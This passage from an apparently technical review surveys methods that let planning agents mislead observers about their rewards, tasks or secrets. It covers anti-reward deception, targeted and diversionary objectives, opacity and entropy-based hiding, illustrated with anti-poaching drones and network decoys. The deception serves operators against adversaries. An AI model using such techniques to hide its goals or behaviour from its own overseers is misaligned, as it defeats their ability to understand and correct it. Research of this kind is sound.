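Chirra and colleagues ran a stronger test, using maximum causal entropy IRL against one of the same techniques, which adds noise to an agent's Q-values as it learns. The correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.31 in random MDPs, 0.11 in FrozenLake and 0.09 in the four rooms. For randomised policies in environments of the same size, the correlations were 0.98, 0.90 and 0.77. The two tests' settings were not identical, but adding noise to Q-values hid the rewards far better than randomisation did, and almost as well as the best version of Chirra and colleagues' own method.

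Their more convincing objection is that the agent's loss of return is hard to control. With the same amount of noise, the return varied widely from one training run to the next, and the method sets no minimum return. A ranger service could not know in advance whether its patrols would still protect the animals.

### Newer guarantees

*Differentially Private Linear Programming* (2025) addresses part of this problem. It divides the privacy budget between the objective and the constraints, and guarantees that the result satisfies the constraints. When the linear program is a planning problem, a private policy can therefore be guaranteed to respect a safety limit. But the privacy guarantee still concerns neighbouring problems, so a large difference between two sites can show in the agent's behaviour.

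Other recent work uses joint differential privacy, which protects each user of a learning system from the others. If one user's data changes, what everyone else sees must stay almost the same. *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private* (2026) shows that one learning algorithm is random enough to meet this standard without added noise. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) includes the rule that sets a user's rewards in the protected data. However, the guarantee does not cover the actions in that user's own session, and a poacher watching a patrol sees the equivalent of those actions.

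## How can an agent lead an observer to the wrong reward function?

A randomised policy still reveals the agent's priorities because it chooses the better options more often. To mislead an observer about its rewards, an agent has to deliberately spend time on things it values less. That lowers its return, so the planner has to decide which misleading behaviour to use and how much return to give up for it.

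### The Max Misinformation algorithm

Chirra and colleagues give the agent a second reward function, the anti-reward, which pays it for behaviour that the true reward function discourages. Their Max Misinformation algorithm collects as much anti-reward as it can while keeping the true return above a floor:

maximise Σ r⁻(s, a) · x(s, a)

subject to Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a) ≥ E_min and the usual flow constraints

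Here r is the true reward, r⁻ the anti-reward and x the occupancy measure. The constraints are the same as in the randomisation method from the previous section, but the objective is different. The operator can set the floor as high as the best possible return, which rules out deception, or as low as the true return of an agent that maximises only the anti-reward.

If the planner knows how actions change the state, this is a linear program. If not, the agent can learn the policy by trial and error:

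1. Choose a weight w and train the agent on the combined reward w · r + r⁻.
2. Measure the agent's true return. If it is below the floor, raise w. If it is above the floor, lower w.
3. Repeat until the true return is close to the floor.

### Building the anti-reward

The simpler of the two versions starts from a policy π* that is nearly optimal for the true reward but has a little randomness, so that every action has some chance. The anti-reward is

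r⁻(s, a) = −ln π*(a | s)

An action that a nearly optimal agent would rarely take therefore has a high anti-reward. Chirra and colleagues call this version trajectory-based because they derive it by making the agent's paths as different as possible from the optimal ones. In their example, the agent chooses once among three options with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The nearly optimal policy chooses them about 2%, 12% and 87% of the time, so their anti-rewards are about 4.1, 2.1 and 0.1.

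These anti-rewards reverse the order of the true rewards, since each extra unit of true reward lowers the anti-reward by 2. The same reversal happens in problems with many states. If π* is a maximum-entropy policy, the cancellation from the previous section's proof makes any policy's total anti-reward equal to a constant minus a positive multiple of its true return. Maximising the anti-reward therefore means lowering the true return to the floor, and all policies whose true return equals the floor are equally good.

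That is a weakness because these policies can affect the observer very differently. With a floor of 2, the agent in the example could always take the middle option, split its choices evenly between the best and the worst, or choose at random. In each case its average reward is 2 and its average anti-reward is 2.1. But under the first policy the observer concludes that the middle option is the best, under the second it cannot choose between the best and the worst, and under the third it learns nothing. The program scores all three policies equally, so the result depends on the software that solves it and on small errors in what the agent has learned.

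The other version is occupancy-based. It looks for an anti-reward that draws the agent to places where an optimal agent would spend little time:

1. Start with the occupancy measure of a random policy, x⁻.
2. Give each state and action an anti-reward that is high if x⁻ visits it more than the optimal policy does. One choice is the ratio x⁻/x*, where x* is the optimal policy's occupancy measure.
3. Find the best policy for this anti-reward, and make its occupancy measure the new x⁻.
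4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In the example with three options, the first round gives anti-rewards of about 21, 2.8 and 0.4, so the best policy always takes the worst option. The second round gives about 63, 0 and 0. This settles the tie, because with a floor of 2 the agent now has to split its choices evenly between the worst and best options.

Neither version depends on how the observer infers the reward function. Chirra and colleagues considered directly maximising the error in the observer's estimate, but decided against it because the resulting policy would be specific to one IRL algorithm.

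### Results by environment

The main test was the same as for randomised policies, with an observer who knew the agent's exact occupancy measure. The table gives the correlation between the recovered and true rewards, with the EPIC distance in brackets. An observer who has learned nothing would have a correlation of about 0 and an EPIC distance of about 0.71.

| Environment | Trajectory-based | Occupancy-based |
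|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 0.58 (0.45) | 0.77 (0.33) |
| FrozenLake, 5 × 5 | 0.17 (0.64) | 0.46 (0.52) |
| FrozenLake, 10 × 10 | 0.14 (0.65) | 0.26 (0.61) |
| Four rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.05 (0.69) | 0.16 (0.64) |
| Four rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.05 (0.69) | 0.11 (0.67) |
| Company network | 0.22 (0.67) | 0.46 (0.51) |

The trajectory-based version hid the rewards well in the grids, where randomised policies had correlations between 0.41 and 0.90. It was less successful in random MDPs, where a correlation of 0.58 still gives the observer a fair idea of the agent's priorities. In the company network, an administrator switches between 25 configurations to slow down attackers and tries to hide how well each one resists attack. Randomisation did better there, with a correlation of 0.09.

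The occupancy-based figures use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much visiting time the planner would have to move, and how far, to turn one occupancy measure into the other. Chirra and colleagues also tried six other measures, and none was best everywhere. One of them, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, lowered the correlation in random MDPs to 0.43, a better result than the trajectory-based version's.

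A separate test compared the algorithm with its strongest rival, the Q-value noise from the previous section:

| Environment | Noise | Trajectory-based | Occupancy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 0.31 (0.58) | 0.30 (0.58) | 0.67 (0.39) |
| FrozenLake, 5 × 5 | 0.11 (0.67) | 0.05 (0.72) | 0.34 (0.57) |
| Four rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.09 (0.67) | 0.03 (0.69) | 0.22 (0.62) |

The trajectory-based version beat the noise by at most 0.06, and the occupancy-based version did worse than the noise in all three environments. A lead this small means little, because the trajectory-based version scored 0.58 in random MDPs in the first test and 0.30 in the second, and each figure is an average over only five examples. The better reason to choose the anti-reward over noise is that it sets a minimum return.

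All the correlations are positive. Observers mostly ended up with an estimate that had little to do with the truth. They didn't come to think that the worst states were the best, which would have made the correlations negative. The algorithm therefore protects the secret, but the operator can't choose what the observer will believe.

The trial-and-error algorithm also makes the agent easier to predict, because its policy always takes the same action in the same state, whereas the linear program can split the agent's time between options. An adversary planning an ambush may not care what a patrol values if they know where it will be. Chirra and colleagues suggest preparing several anti-rewards, planning a policy for each, and picking one policy at random before each run. Each policy meets the floor on return, so the mixture does too. A mixture of five policies hid the rewards about as well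 as a single policy did. Adding randomness to the actions of a single policy takes less computation, but the return can then fall below the floor, and in their tests it did so slightly.

### Three objectives over occupancy measures

Kim and colleagues let the operator choose the false conclusion. They begin with an honest plan, x*, which maximises the return and visits the goal states at least a set number of times. They then add a term to the objective for each of the three types of deception from the first section.

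Diversionary deception rewards the agent for differing from the honest plan in any way:

maximise Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a) + β · Σ (x(s, a) − x*(s, a))²

Targeted deception penalises the agent for differing from a target, x_tar, that the operator has picked:

maximise Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a) − β · Σ (x(s, a) − x_tar(s, a))²

Equivocal deception penalises any difference between the time spent in the goal states and the time spent in a set of decoy states:

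maximise Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a) − β · (visits to goal states − visits to decoy states)²

The number β is the deception weight. The flow constraints and the minimum number of visits to the goal states apply in all three cases.

Targeted deception exploits the fact that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers rewards from the states an agent visits. If the agent's visits match those of an agent that really values the decoy, the observer should conclude that it values the decoy. A natural plan to imitate is therefore the one that would be best under the decoy's rewards.

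Equivocal deception has a weaker basis, because equal visits don't always suggest equal value. Suppose the drone's base is next to the ridge but a long flight from the waterhole. If the drone spends as much time at the waterhole as on the ridge, it is making more effort for the waterhole, and an observer who knows the map can infer that the waterhole is worth more.

In an earlier version of equivocal deception, Kim and colleagues required the two numbers of visits to be exactly equal. They replaced this requirement with a penalty because some problems have no plan that satisfies it.

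The targeted and equivocal objectives each have a single peak, which standard software can find efficiently. The diversionary objective is harder to maximize because it increases with distance from x* in every direction, so it can have many peaks. Finding the highest one can take a very long time in a large problem.

### An example with two sites

Suppose the drone from the previous section chooses every morning between the waterhole, where a day is worth 1, and the meadow, where a day is worth 0.9. There is only one state, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the discounted visits add up to 10. An honest drone always goes to the waterhole and gets a return of 10, while a drone that always goes to the meadow gets 9.

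The rangers want poachers to think that the meadow is the better site, so they set a target of 0 visits to the waterhole and 10 to the meadow. If v is the number of visits to the waterhole, the return is 9 + 0.1v, and each of the two entries differs from its target by v. The objective is therefore

9 + 0.1v − 2βv²

This is highest at v = 0.025/β. With β = 0.01, the drone makes 2.5 visits to the waterhole and 7.5 to the meadow. Its return is 9.25, a loss of 7.5%. A poacher who sees the drone at the meadow three days out of four will conclude that the meadow is worth more.

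With diversionary deception, the objective is

9 + 0.1v + 2β(10 − v)²

The graph of this function curves upwards, so its highest value is at one of the two ends. Always going to the waterhole gives 10, and always going to the meadow gives 9 + 200β. The drone therefore always makes the honest choice, the waterhole, when β is below 0.005, and always goes to the meadow when β is above 0.005.

Equivocal deception treats the waterhole as the goal and the meadow as the decoy. This table compares the three types at two weights, along with the most that each could lose according to the bounds in the next part:

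| Type | β | Visits to waterhole | Visits to meadow | Lost return | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 0.004 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 3.75% | 10% |
| Targeted | 0.01 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5% | 25% |
| Diversionary | 0.004 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 8% |
| Diversionary | 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10% | 20% |
| Equivocal | 0.004 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 1.9% | 4% |
| Equivocal | 0.01 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 3.75% | 10% |

Rangers who are willing to lose 5% of their return can use targeted deception with β set to 0.005, which splits the visits evenly. With diversionary deception, no weight gives a loss of 5%. The rangers could instead replace the weight with a minimum return, as Chirra and colleagues do. With a minimum of 9.5, the plan that differs most from the honest one also splits the visits evenly.

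The drone loses little return by deceiving the observer in this example because the meadow is almost as good as the waterhole. If the only alternative were the ridge, which is worth nothing, the drone would have to spend more than half its time there to make it look like the better site, and would lose more than half its return.

This also affects which false belief diversionary deception produces. If the drone can choose between all three sites, the meadow and the ridge are equally far from the honest plan, so the program picks the meadow because the drone gives up less reward that way. The poachers are then wrong about the best site, but they have learned the second-best one and will find animals there. Rangers who want to send poachers to an empty site have to use targeted deception and accept the lower reward.

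### Bounds on the lost return

Kim and colleagues prove a limit on how much return each type of deception can cost. Let R* be the return of the honest plan and R_d the return of the deceptive plan, x_d. For diversionary deception, the proof goes as follows:

1. The honest plan also satisfies the constraints, and its deception term is zero, so its score in the diversionary objective is R*. The deceptive plan has the highest score, so R_d + β · Σ (x_d − x*)² ≥ R*.
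2. Rearranging gives R* − R_d ≤ β · Σ (x_d − x*)².
3. Expanding the square gives Σ x*² − 2 · Σ x* · x_d + Σ x_d². The entries of an occupancy measure are never negative, so dropping the middle term can only make the total larger.
4. The entries of x_d add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the sum of their squares is at most 1/(1 − γ)².
5. Dividing by R* gives the share of the return that the agent can lose.

The result is

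lost share ≤ (β/R*) · [Σ x*² + 1/(1 − γ)²]

In the two-site example, the bound is (β/10) · (100 + 100) = 20β. At β = 0.005, where the drone switches to the meadow, the bound is 10%, and the drone loses exactly that much.

The other two proofs begin in the same way, by comparing the deceptive plan's score with the honest plan's. For equivocal deception, the bound is

lost share ≤ (β/R*) · (visits to goal states − visits to decoy states)²

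where the visits are those of the honest plan. If the honest plan already visits both sets equally, equivocal deception costs nothing.

For targeted deception, with n as the number of combinations of state and action, the bound is

lost share ≤ (β/R*) · [Σ (x*² − 2 · x_tar · x*) − 1/(n(1 − γ)²) + 2 · max(x_tar)/(1 − γ)]

In the example, this is (0.01/10) · (100 − 50 + 200) = 25%. The drone actually loses 7.5%, and even a drone that never visited the waterhole would lose only 10%.

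A simpler argument gives a better bound. The comparison of scores shows that R* − R_d ≤ β · [Σ (x* − x_tar)² − Σ (x_d − x_tar)²]. The second sum can't be negative, so the loss is at most β · Σ (x* − x_tar)². This bound is never larger than the published one as long as the agent could follow the target plan. In the example, it is 20% instead of 25%. It also shows more clearly that the agent loses little reward when the target already resembles the honest plan.

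Kim and colleagues recommend using the bounds to choose the weight, but for targeted deception this can rule out deception entirely. In the example, rangers who wanted a guarantee that they would lose no more than 5% would have to set β to 0.002. The drone only starts to deceive when β is above 0.0025, so it would not deceive at that setting. The rangers would do better to try several weights and compare the returns, which the planner computes anyway.

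### How the discount factor affects the bound

Kim and colleagues remark that targeted deception lowers the return most when the agent puts less emphasis on future rewards, that is, when γ is small. The example shows the opposite. If the target is always to go to the meadow, the bound works out as 2.5β/(1 − γ), which grows with γ. So does the actual loss at β = 0.01:

| Discount factor | Bound | Lost return |
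|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 250% | 9.75% |

The remark may come from the middle term of the bound, which is negative and grows in magnitude as γ rises. But the other terms also depend on γ, because the entries of x* and x_tar add up to 1/(1 − γ). If the honest plan and the target divide the agent's time in the same proportions for every γ, the expression in square brackets grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)², while R* grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). The bound therefore grows with γ in any such problem. An operator who followed the remark would expect deception to sacrifice the least reward for agents with long-term goals, but the guarantee is weakest for those agents.

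### The network-defence experiment

Kim and colleagues tested all three types on the simulated network of five agents introduced earlier. At each step, an agent's condition is normal, targeted, exploited or breached, and it can wait, defend itself or reset. A real agent receives a reward of 10 per step. It loses 0.1 if an attacker has targeted it, 3 if the attacker has exploited a weakness and 4 after a full breach. Defending subtracts another 5. Resetting subtracts 20 in any condition, instead of the other losses. A decoy's rewards and penalties are 1% as large. The planner treats the five agents as a single system with 12⁵ = 248,832 combinations of states and actions.

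Three adversaries watched the network, each using a different one of the IRL algorithms described earlier. Their scores gave a weight of 1 to the normal condition, 0.75 to targeted, 0.5 to exploited and 0.25 to breached. These weights are a strange choice because a high estimate for the breached condition raises the score, even though Kim and colleagues say a real agent should stand out by having a higher reward when normal and a lower one when breached.

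They ran 100 trials at each deception weight. With diversionary deception, deep IRL picked a real agent in this many of them:

| β | One real agent, four decoys | Two real agents, three decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 33 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 34 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 28 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 42 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 4 |

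An adversary guessing at random would be right 20 times with one real agent and 40 times with two. With one real agent, the deception had no effect up to a weight of 0.3 and worked perfectly at 0.4. The two-site example has a similar sudden switch.

A higher weight did not always deceive the adversary better. At a weight of 0.9, the adversary picked the real agent 42 times, twice as often as chance and more often than any single decoy. At 1.0, it picked correctly 22 times, about as often as chance. Raising the weight can never bring the best solution closer to the honest plan, so the network's behaviour was at least as far from that plan at 0.9 as at 0.4. But the diversionary objective measures only how different the behaviour is, not what an observer would conclude from it, and very different behaviour can still reveal the real agent. An operator would have to test each weight against a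 simulated adversary before using it.

Targeted deception was more dependable. At weights of 0.2 and above, the adversary rated the chosen decoy above the real agent, and deep IRL did not identify the real agent in any trial. Specifying the false belief helps because, as the weight rises, the agents' behaviour moves towards a particular pattern that the adversary will misread, not just away from the honest one.

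The results for equivocal deception were mixed. At weights of 300 and above, the adversary's average ratings of the real agent and the chosen decoy stayed close together, as intended. But these are averages over 100 trials, and they could be close even if most trials clearly favoured one agent or the other. An adversary that can't tell the two apart will also still attack the real agent about half the time, which may be too often for an operator with only one important machine. The weight of 300 doesn't mean that equivocal deception sacrifices more reward than the other types, because its penalty measures something different.

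At weights that deceived the adversary, the network kept at least 97% of its best return with all three types of deception, and over 98% with the targeted and equivocal types.

### Does the low cost depend on cheap decoys?

Deception probably reduces the network's return so little largely because decoys are given only 1% of a real agent's rewards. Suppose the network's return is the sum of its agents' returns, and one honest real agent earns 100. Each of the four decoys then earns 1, and the total is 104. Even if the decoys gave up all their return to mislead the adversary, the network would keep 100/104, or 96%. With two real agents and three decoys, it would keep 98.5%. A planner that has to change some agent's behaviour will change the decoys' first, because the network loses very little return that way.

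The loss would be much larger if the decoys had useful work to do. This is what the network would lose if deception cost each of the four decoys a quarter of its reward and cost the real agent nothing:

| Decoy's reward as a share of the real agent's | Network's lost return |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 50% | 17% |

A 1% share is realistic for fake machines that exist only to attract attackers. But those machines cost money to buy and run, and the return doesn't include that cost. A ranger service is unlikely to have four spare drones for every one that does real work, and a single drone has no decoys to take the loss for it. In the two-site example, a single drone lost 7.5% of its return by acting as if the slightly worse site were the better one.

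The small rewards also make it hard to explain how the adversary found the real agent when there was no deception. Dividing all of an agent's rewards by 100 does not change its best policy. If every agent maximised its own rewards, the decoys would behave exactly like the real agent, and the adversary could not use IRL to tell them apart. Something else must have distinguished the real agent, possibly the minimum number of visits to the goal states, which applies to the whole network and could make the planner treat some agents differently.

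The trials with two real agents support this suspicion. Both agents had the same rewards and transition probabilities, yet without deception, deep IRL picked the first one in all 100 trials. Since the agents were equally important, the choice must have come from some other difference between them or from a quirk of the adversary's algorithm. So the experiment shows that a planner can control which agent this adversary attacks, but it is weaker evidence that the planner can hide a real difference in value. Repeating the trials with more valuable decoys, and with the real agent in a different position each time, would be a better test.

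## How can an agent limit the information its behaviour carries about a secret?

Tests like the network experiment measure only how well deception works against the inference algorithms the researchers tried. An adversary with a better algorithm might still find the secret. A planner can avoid this problem by limiting how much information about the secret reaches the observer, because no algorithm can recover information the observer never receives.

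### Opacity

A discrete-event system is a model of something that moves between states as events occur. It is opaque if an observer can never be certain of its secret. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) describes the standard observer, which knows the model, sees some of the events and works out every state the system could be in. If at any point all of those states are secret, the system is not opaque.

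Suppose the waterhole and the meadow both lie behind a line of trees. A poacher on a hill sees the drone fly behind the trees but can't see where it goes next. The drone's visits to the waterhole are opaque because every flight that ends there looks the same from the hill as some flight that ends at the meadow.

This is current-state opacity, which concerns where the system is now. Initial-state opacity hides where it started, such as a launch site. Infinite-step opacity also stops the observer from working out the secret later, as the poacher could if the drone left through a gap in the trees that it can reach only from the waterhole. Pre-opacity stops the observer from predicting a visit, which matters if the poacher is planning an ambush. *On Opacity Verification for Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) also defines opacity for whole sequences of events, where every secret sequence must look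 the same as some sequence that isn't secret.

Opacity also depends on whether the observer knows the agent's instructions. If the rangers never send the drone to the meadow, a poacher who knows this can conclude it is at the waterhole. Yin explains that the innocent alternative must then be something the controller would allow, not just something the system could do. This makes planning harder, because every change to the controller also changes what the observer can rule out.

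Opacity can offer very little protection, even when it holds against an informed observer. If the drone goes to the waterhole on 99 of every 100 flights behind the trees, its visits are still opaque, but a poacher who always guesses the waterhole will be right 99% of the time. Shi and Udupa use the same odds to argue that planners should measure how uncertain the observer is.

### Conditional entropy

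Their measure is the conditional entropy of the secret Z given everything the observer sees, Y:

H(Z | Y) = −Σ_y P(y) · Σ_z P(z | y) · log₂ P(z | y)

The inner sum is the entropy of the observer's belief after seeing a particular record y. The outer sum averages this over all the records the agent's policy could produce. For the poacher behind the trees, 99-to-1 odds leave 0.08 bits of uncertainty, and even odds leave 1 bit. The information the agent has leaked is H(Z) − H(Z | Y), the observer's uncertainty before observation minus its uncertainty after. The entropy of the policy itself is a different quantity, and it doesn't protect the agent's rewards.

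Fano's inequality converts this uncertainty into a minimum error rate. For two possible secrets, the probability P_e that the observer guesses wrong must satisfy

h(P_e) ≥ H(Z | Y), where h(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

Suppose the two secrets are equally likely at first and the agent's behaviour leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the secret. Since h(0.11) ≈ 0.5, any observer will be wrong at least 11% of the time, whatever algorithm it uses and even if it knows the agent's policy. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (Hu and Xing, 2012) also gives an upper limit of half the entropy, so the best possible observer would be wrong between 11% and 25% of the time.

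With M possible secrets, the inequality becomes

h(P_e) + P_e · log₂(M − 1) ≥ H(Z | Y)

The proof in *Quantum information theory* splits the observer's uncertainty into two parts. The observer doesn't know whether its guess is right, which accounts for at most h(P_e) bits. If the guess is wrong, it also doesn't know which of the other M − 1 secrets is the true one, which accounts for at most log₂(M − 1) bits. (Shi and Udupa print a simplified version that divides by log(M − 1), so it doesn't work for two secrets.)

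The guarantee is weak unless the entropy is close to its maximum. To ensure that the observer is wrong at least 40% of the time, the agent must leave 0.97 bits of entropy out of a possible 1.

### Observers with limited sensors

An observer who sees every state knows the agent's position, whatever policy the agent follows. The methods in this section therefore depend on the observer having an incomplete view, unless the secret is something the observer can't see directly, such as the agent's task.

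In an example from Shi and Udupa, an agent has two steps, and at each one it can wait or leave. If it leaves, it goes to site 1 or site 2 with equal probability and stays there. Each site has a sensor that detects the agent half the time. The secret is whether the agent ends up at site 1.

An agent that leaves at once gives the sensor two chances to detect it. It escapes detection on a quarter of its runs, so the observer has 0.25 bits of uncertainty. An agent that waits first gives the sensor only one chance, which raises the uncertainty to 0.5 bits, but it has to remember that it has already waited. Without memory, it must leave with the same probability at both steps, which limits the uncertainty to about 0.41 bits.

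### Computing the policy

The linear programs described earlier can't maximise conditional entropy, because it depends on the observer's whole record and isn't a sum of costs for individual states. Shi, Bu and Fu (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes*, use a policy gradient instead, which means improving a policy through many small changes:

1. Give every action in every state an adjustable number, θ(s, a). The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(θ(s, a)).
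2. Simulate many runs and note what the observer's sensors would record in each.
3. Work out what the observer would believe after each record. Let αₜ(j) be the probability that the sensors produce the record up to time t and the agent is then in state j. It follows from the previous step: αₜ(j) = P(reading at t | j) · Σᵢ αₜ₋₁(i) · P(j | i). At the end, the secret states' share of the total is the observer's belief that the secret holds.
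4. Differentiate this calculation to find how a small change in each θ would affect the entropy.
5. Change θ in the direction that increases H(Z | Y) + λ · (return − floor). Raise λ if the return is below the floor and lower it if the return is above.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the policy settles.

If the secret is the initial state, the algorithm works backwards from the last reading to the first. Shi and Udupa do the same calculations with matrices and extend the method to secrets about whole sequences. They add to each state a record of the agent's progress through a task, so the progress at the end of the run is part of the last state and can be treated as a last-state secret.

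They prove that, under certain conditions, the algorithm settles on a policy that meets the floor and that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might still be better. The policies in their grid tests also have no memory of earlier steps, although the two-site example shows that memory can help.

### How much uncertainty do these policies leave?

Both studies tested a robot on a 6 × 6 grid where it sometimes slipped sideways. Shi and colleagues used four sensors that detected the robot 90% of the time within their range, and runs of ten steps. Shi and Udupa used five sensors that detected it 70% of the time, and runs of twelve steps. They also tested a task secret on a small network of seven states. In this table, the error ranges come from Fano's inequality and the upper limit of half the entropy, which also holds for more than two secrets, as Sason and Verdú (2017),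 in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, note:

| Study | Secret | Entropy left (maximum) | Best observer's error | Return (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Is the last state secret? | 0.930 (1) | 35–47% | 0.328 (0.3) |
| Shi and colleagues | Which of four starting corners? | 0.329 (2) | 4–16% | 0.301 (0.3) |
| Shi and Udupa | Is the last state secret? | 0.888 (1) | 31–44% | 0.313 (0.3) |
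| Shi and Udupa | Which of three starting cells? | 1.01 (1.58) | 23–50% | 0.311 (0.3) |
| Shi and Udupa | Which of four stages of a task? | 1.115 (2) | 38%, measured | 0.207 (0.2) |

The high entropy in the last-state results depends partly on how often the agent ends in a secret state, which the agent also controls. An entropy of 0.930 is possible only if the agent ends in one on roughly 35% to 65% of its runs. An agent with no reason to visit those states would have to go there just to raise its entropy. If it never went there, its entropy would be 0, the same as for an agent that the observer always detects there.

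The starting position is a better test because the agent can't change it. In the 2024 study, the observer could identify the correct corner at least 84% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, so the policy hid very little. The robot did better in the 2025 study, where the sensors were less reliable and none covered a starting cell.

Both studies compared their method with rewarding the agent for random actions. In the 2024 last-state test, randomness left the observer with less than 0.4 bits of uncertainty, and adding more pushed the return below the required minimum. In the task test, the observer misjudged the agent's progress about 20% of the time when the agent acted randomly and 38% of the time with the new method. A planner that knows where the sensors are can therefore hide much more than one that only adds randomness.

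The agent gave up a lot of reward for this protection. In the task test, one goal state had a reward of 1 per step but was in full view of the observer, so the agent chose another with a reward of 0.1. On the grids, the robot kept moving between sensor areas when it could have collected more reward by staying at a goal.

### Hiding which task the agent is doing

In *Minimizing the Information Leakage Regarding High-Level Task Specifications*, Hibbard, Savas and colleagues (2019) describe how an agent can hide its task from an observer who sees its whole path. In their example, an agent must deliver supplies to site C, and the observer knows that the destination could be A, B or C. (The paper's list of candidate tasks omits B, apparently by mistake.) If the agent goes only to C, its task is obvious, so it should visit all three sites with equal probability.

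The observer treats a task as a candidate if the agent's policy completes it with at least probability β. Its belief in each candidate is that task's completion probability divided by the total for all candidates. The planner maximises the entropy of these beliefs while ensuring that the agent completes its true task with at least probability Γ.

Their experiments used β = 0.8 and Γ = 0.95. With these values, the rule gives the following results for the three sites:

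| Delivers to A | Delivers to B | Delivers to C | Observer's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 95% | 0 bits |
| 79% | 80% | 95% | 0.99 bits |
| 80% | 80% | 95% | 1.58 bits |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.58 bits |

The jump between the second and third rows comes from the threshold. A real observer would be unlikely to change its conclusion just because the agent visited A 80% of the time instead of 79%.

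The agent also has to carry out the decoy tasks. In one test, the true task was to be at a blue base at steps 9 and 10, and the decoy task was to be at a red base at steps 29 and 30. The agent kept the observer's uncertainty at the maximum of 1 bit, but its trip took three times as long as the true task required.

Fano's inequality doesn't guarantee this agent's secrecy, because the entropy describes the beliefs of one observer who interprets behaviour by one rule. An observer who knew how the agent plans might guess the secret more accurately. In the third row of the table, the agent skips each decoy site 20% of the time but its true destination only 5% of the time, so a skipped site is probably a decoy. The policy in the last row is safer because the agent can follow it whichever task is real.

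The exact version of the method tracks the agent's progress on every candidate task at once, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of candidates. Hibbard and colleagues therefore also offer an approximation that tracks only where the agent is at each step. It uses lower limits on the probability of completing a task, such as

P(at the base at steps 9 and 10) ≥ P(at the base at step 9) + P(at the base at step 10) − 1

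In a test with four outposts to patrol, the exact method took 148 seconds and the approximation took 27. Both left the observer with 1.999 of a possible 2 bits of uncertainty. The approximation underestimates the agent's chance of completing its true task, which the planner calculated as 0.951 but was actually 0.991.

### What if the observer knows more than the planner assumes?

The error rate guaranteed by Fano's inequality holds whatever algorithm the adversary uses, but it depends on the adversary's sensors. Suppose the agent in the two-site example waits and then leaves, but the sensors detect it 90% of the time instead of 50%. The remaining uncertainty falls from 0.5 bits to 0.1, and the guaranteed error rate falls from 11% to about 1%. A hidden camera or a tip from a local guide could also reduce the adversary's uncertainty, and extra information can never increase it on average. The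 operator should therefore plan for the best sensors the adversary might have.

By contrast, the planner can safely overestimate what the observer knows about the policy. Both studies assume that the observer knows the policy, the map and the reliability of each sensor. An observer who knows less can't guess better on average from the same readings.

### When the average hides the worst cases

An entropy of 0.5 bits can mean that the observer is 89% sure of the secret after every run, or that it is certain after half the runs and has no idea after the rest. The agent that waits and then leaves produces the second case. The observer is wrong on 25% of runs, the most that 0.5 bits allows, but it knows the secret whenever a sensor detects the agent.

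The average can even make the more dangerous option look safer. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, compares two programs that handle a secret number. If the number has 64 bits and every value is equally likely, the comparison works out as follows:

| Program's output | Entropy left | Chance of guessing the number in one try |
|---|---|---|
| The whole number if it is divisible by 8, otherwise 1 | 55.8 bits | 1 in 8 |
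| Always the last 9 bits | 55 bits | 1 in 36 million billion |

Bultan's alternative is min-entropy, −log₂ of the probability that the observer's best guess is right. It is 3 bits for the first program and 55 for the second. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) objects that the ranking depends on which secrets are likely. If the number is never divisible by 8, the first program reveals nothing more about it, and the number is easier to guess from the second program's output.

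Min-entropy doesn't solve the agent's problem either, because it also averages over everything the observer might see. An agent that the sensors catch on half its runs has a min-entropy of 0.42 bits, while one that always leaves the observer 89% sure has only 0.17 bits. An operator who can't accept a single exposure would still prefer the second agent.

That operator needs a limit on the observer's confidence after every possible record. Yin notes that checking such a limit is often undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. This is because a system with no time limit can lead the observer to infinitely many different beliefs. It is easier to limit the probability that the observer ever becomes certain. For the agent that waits and then leaves, that probability is 50%.

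If the run has a fixed length, a computer could in principle check every record, but there may be too many. In Shi and Udupa's grid test, the observer gets one of six readings at each of 13 moments, which allows up to 6¹³, or about 13 billion, records. Checking yes-or-no opacity is similarly hard because the standard method may have to consider every set of states the observer could think possible. A grid of 36 cells has 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, such sets.

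Both studies therefore offer a way to estimate the entropy from simulated runs, but Shi and colleagues still name computation as their method's main drawback. Sampling can give a good estimate of the average uncertainty but miss a rare record that reveals the secret.

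## Does deception still work on an observer who learns or expects it?

The planners in the previous section allow for an observer who knows the agent's policy. Most other methods assume that the planner can predict how the observer reasons and that the observer does not expect deception.

*Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (2025) studies what each side should do when the agent doesn't know the observer's method and so can't tell which path will mislead the observer. The observer doesn't know whether to trust the path. In practice, an observer may trust the agent at first and learn from repeated encounters, or may expect deception from the start.

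### Repeated encounters

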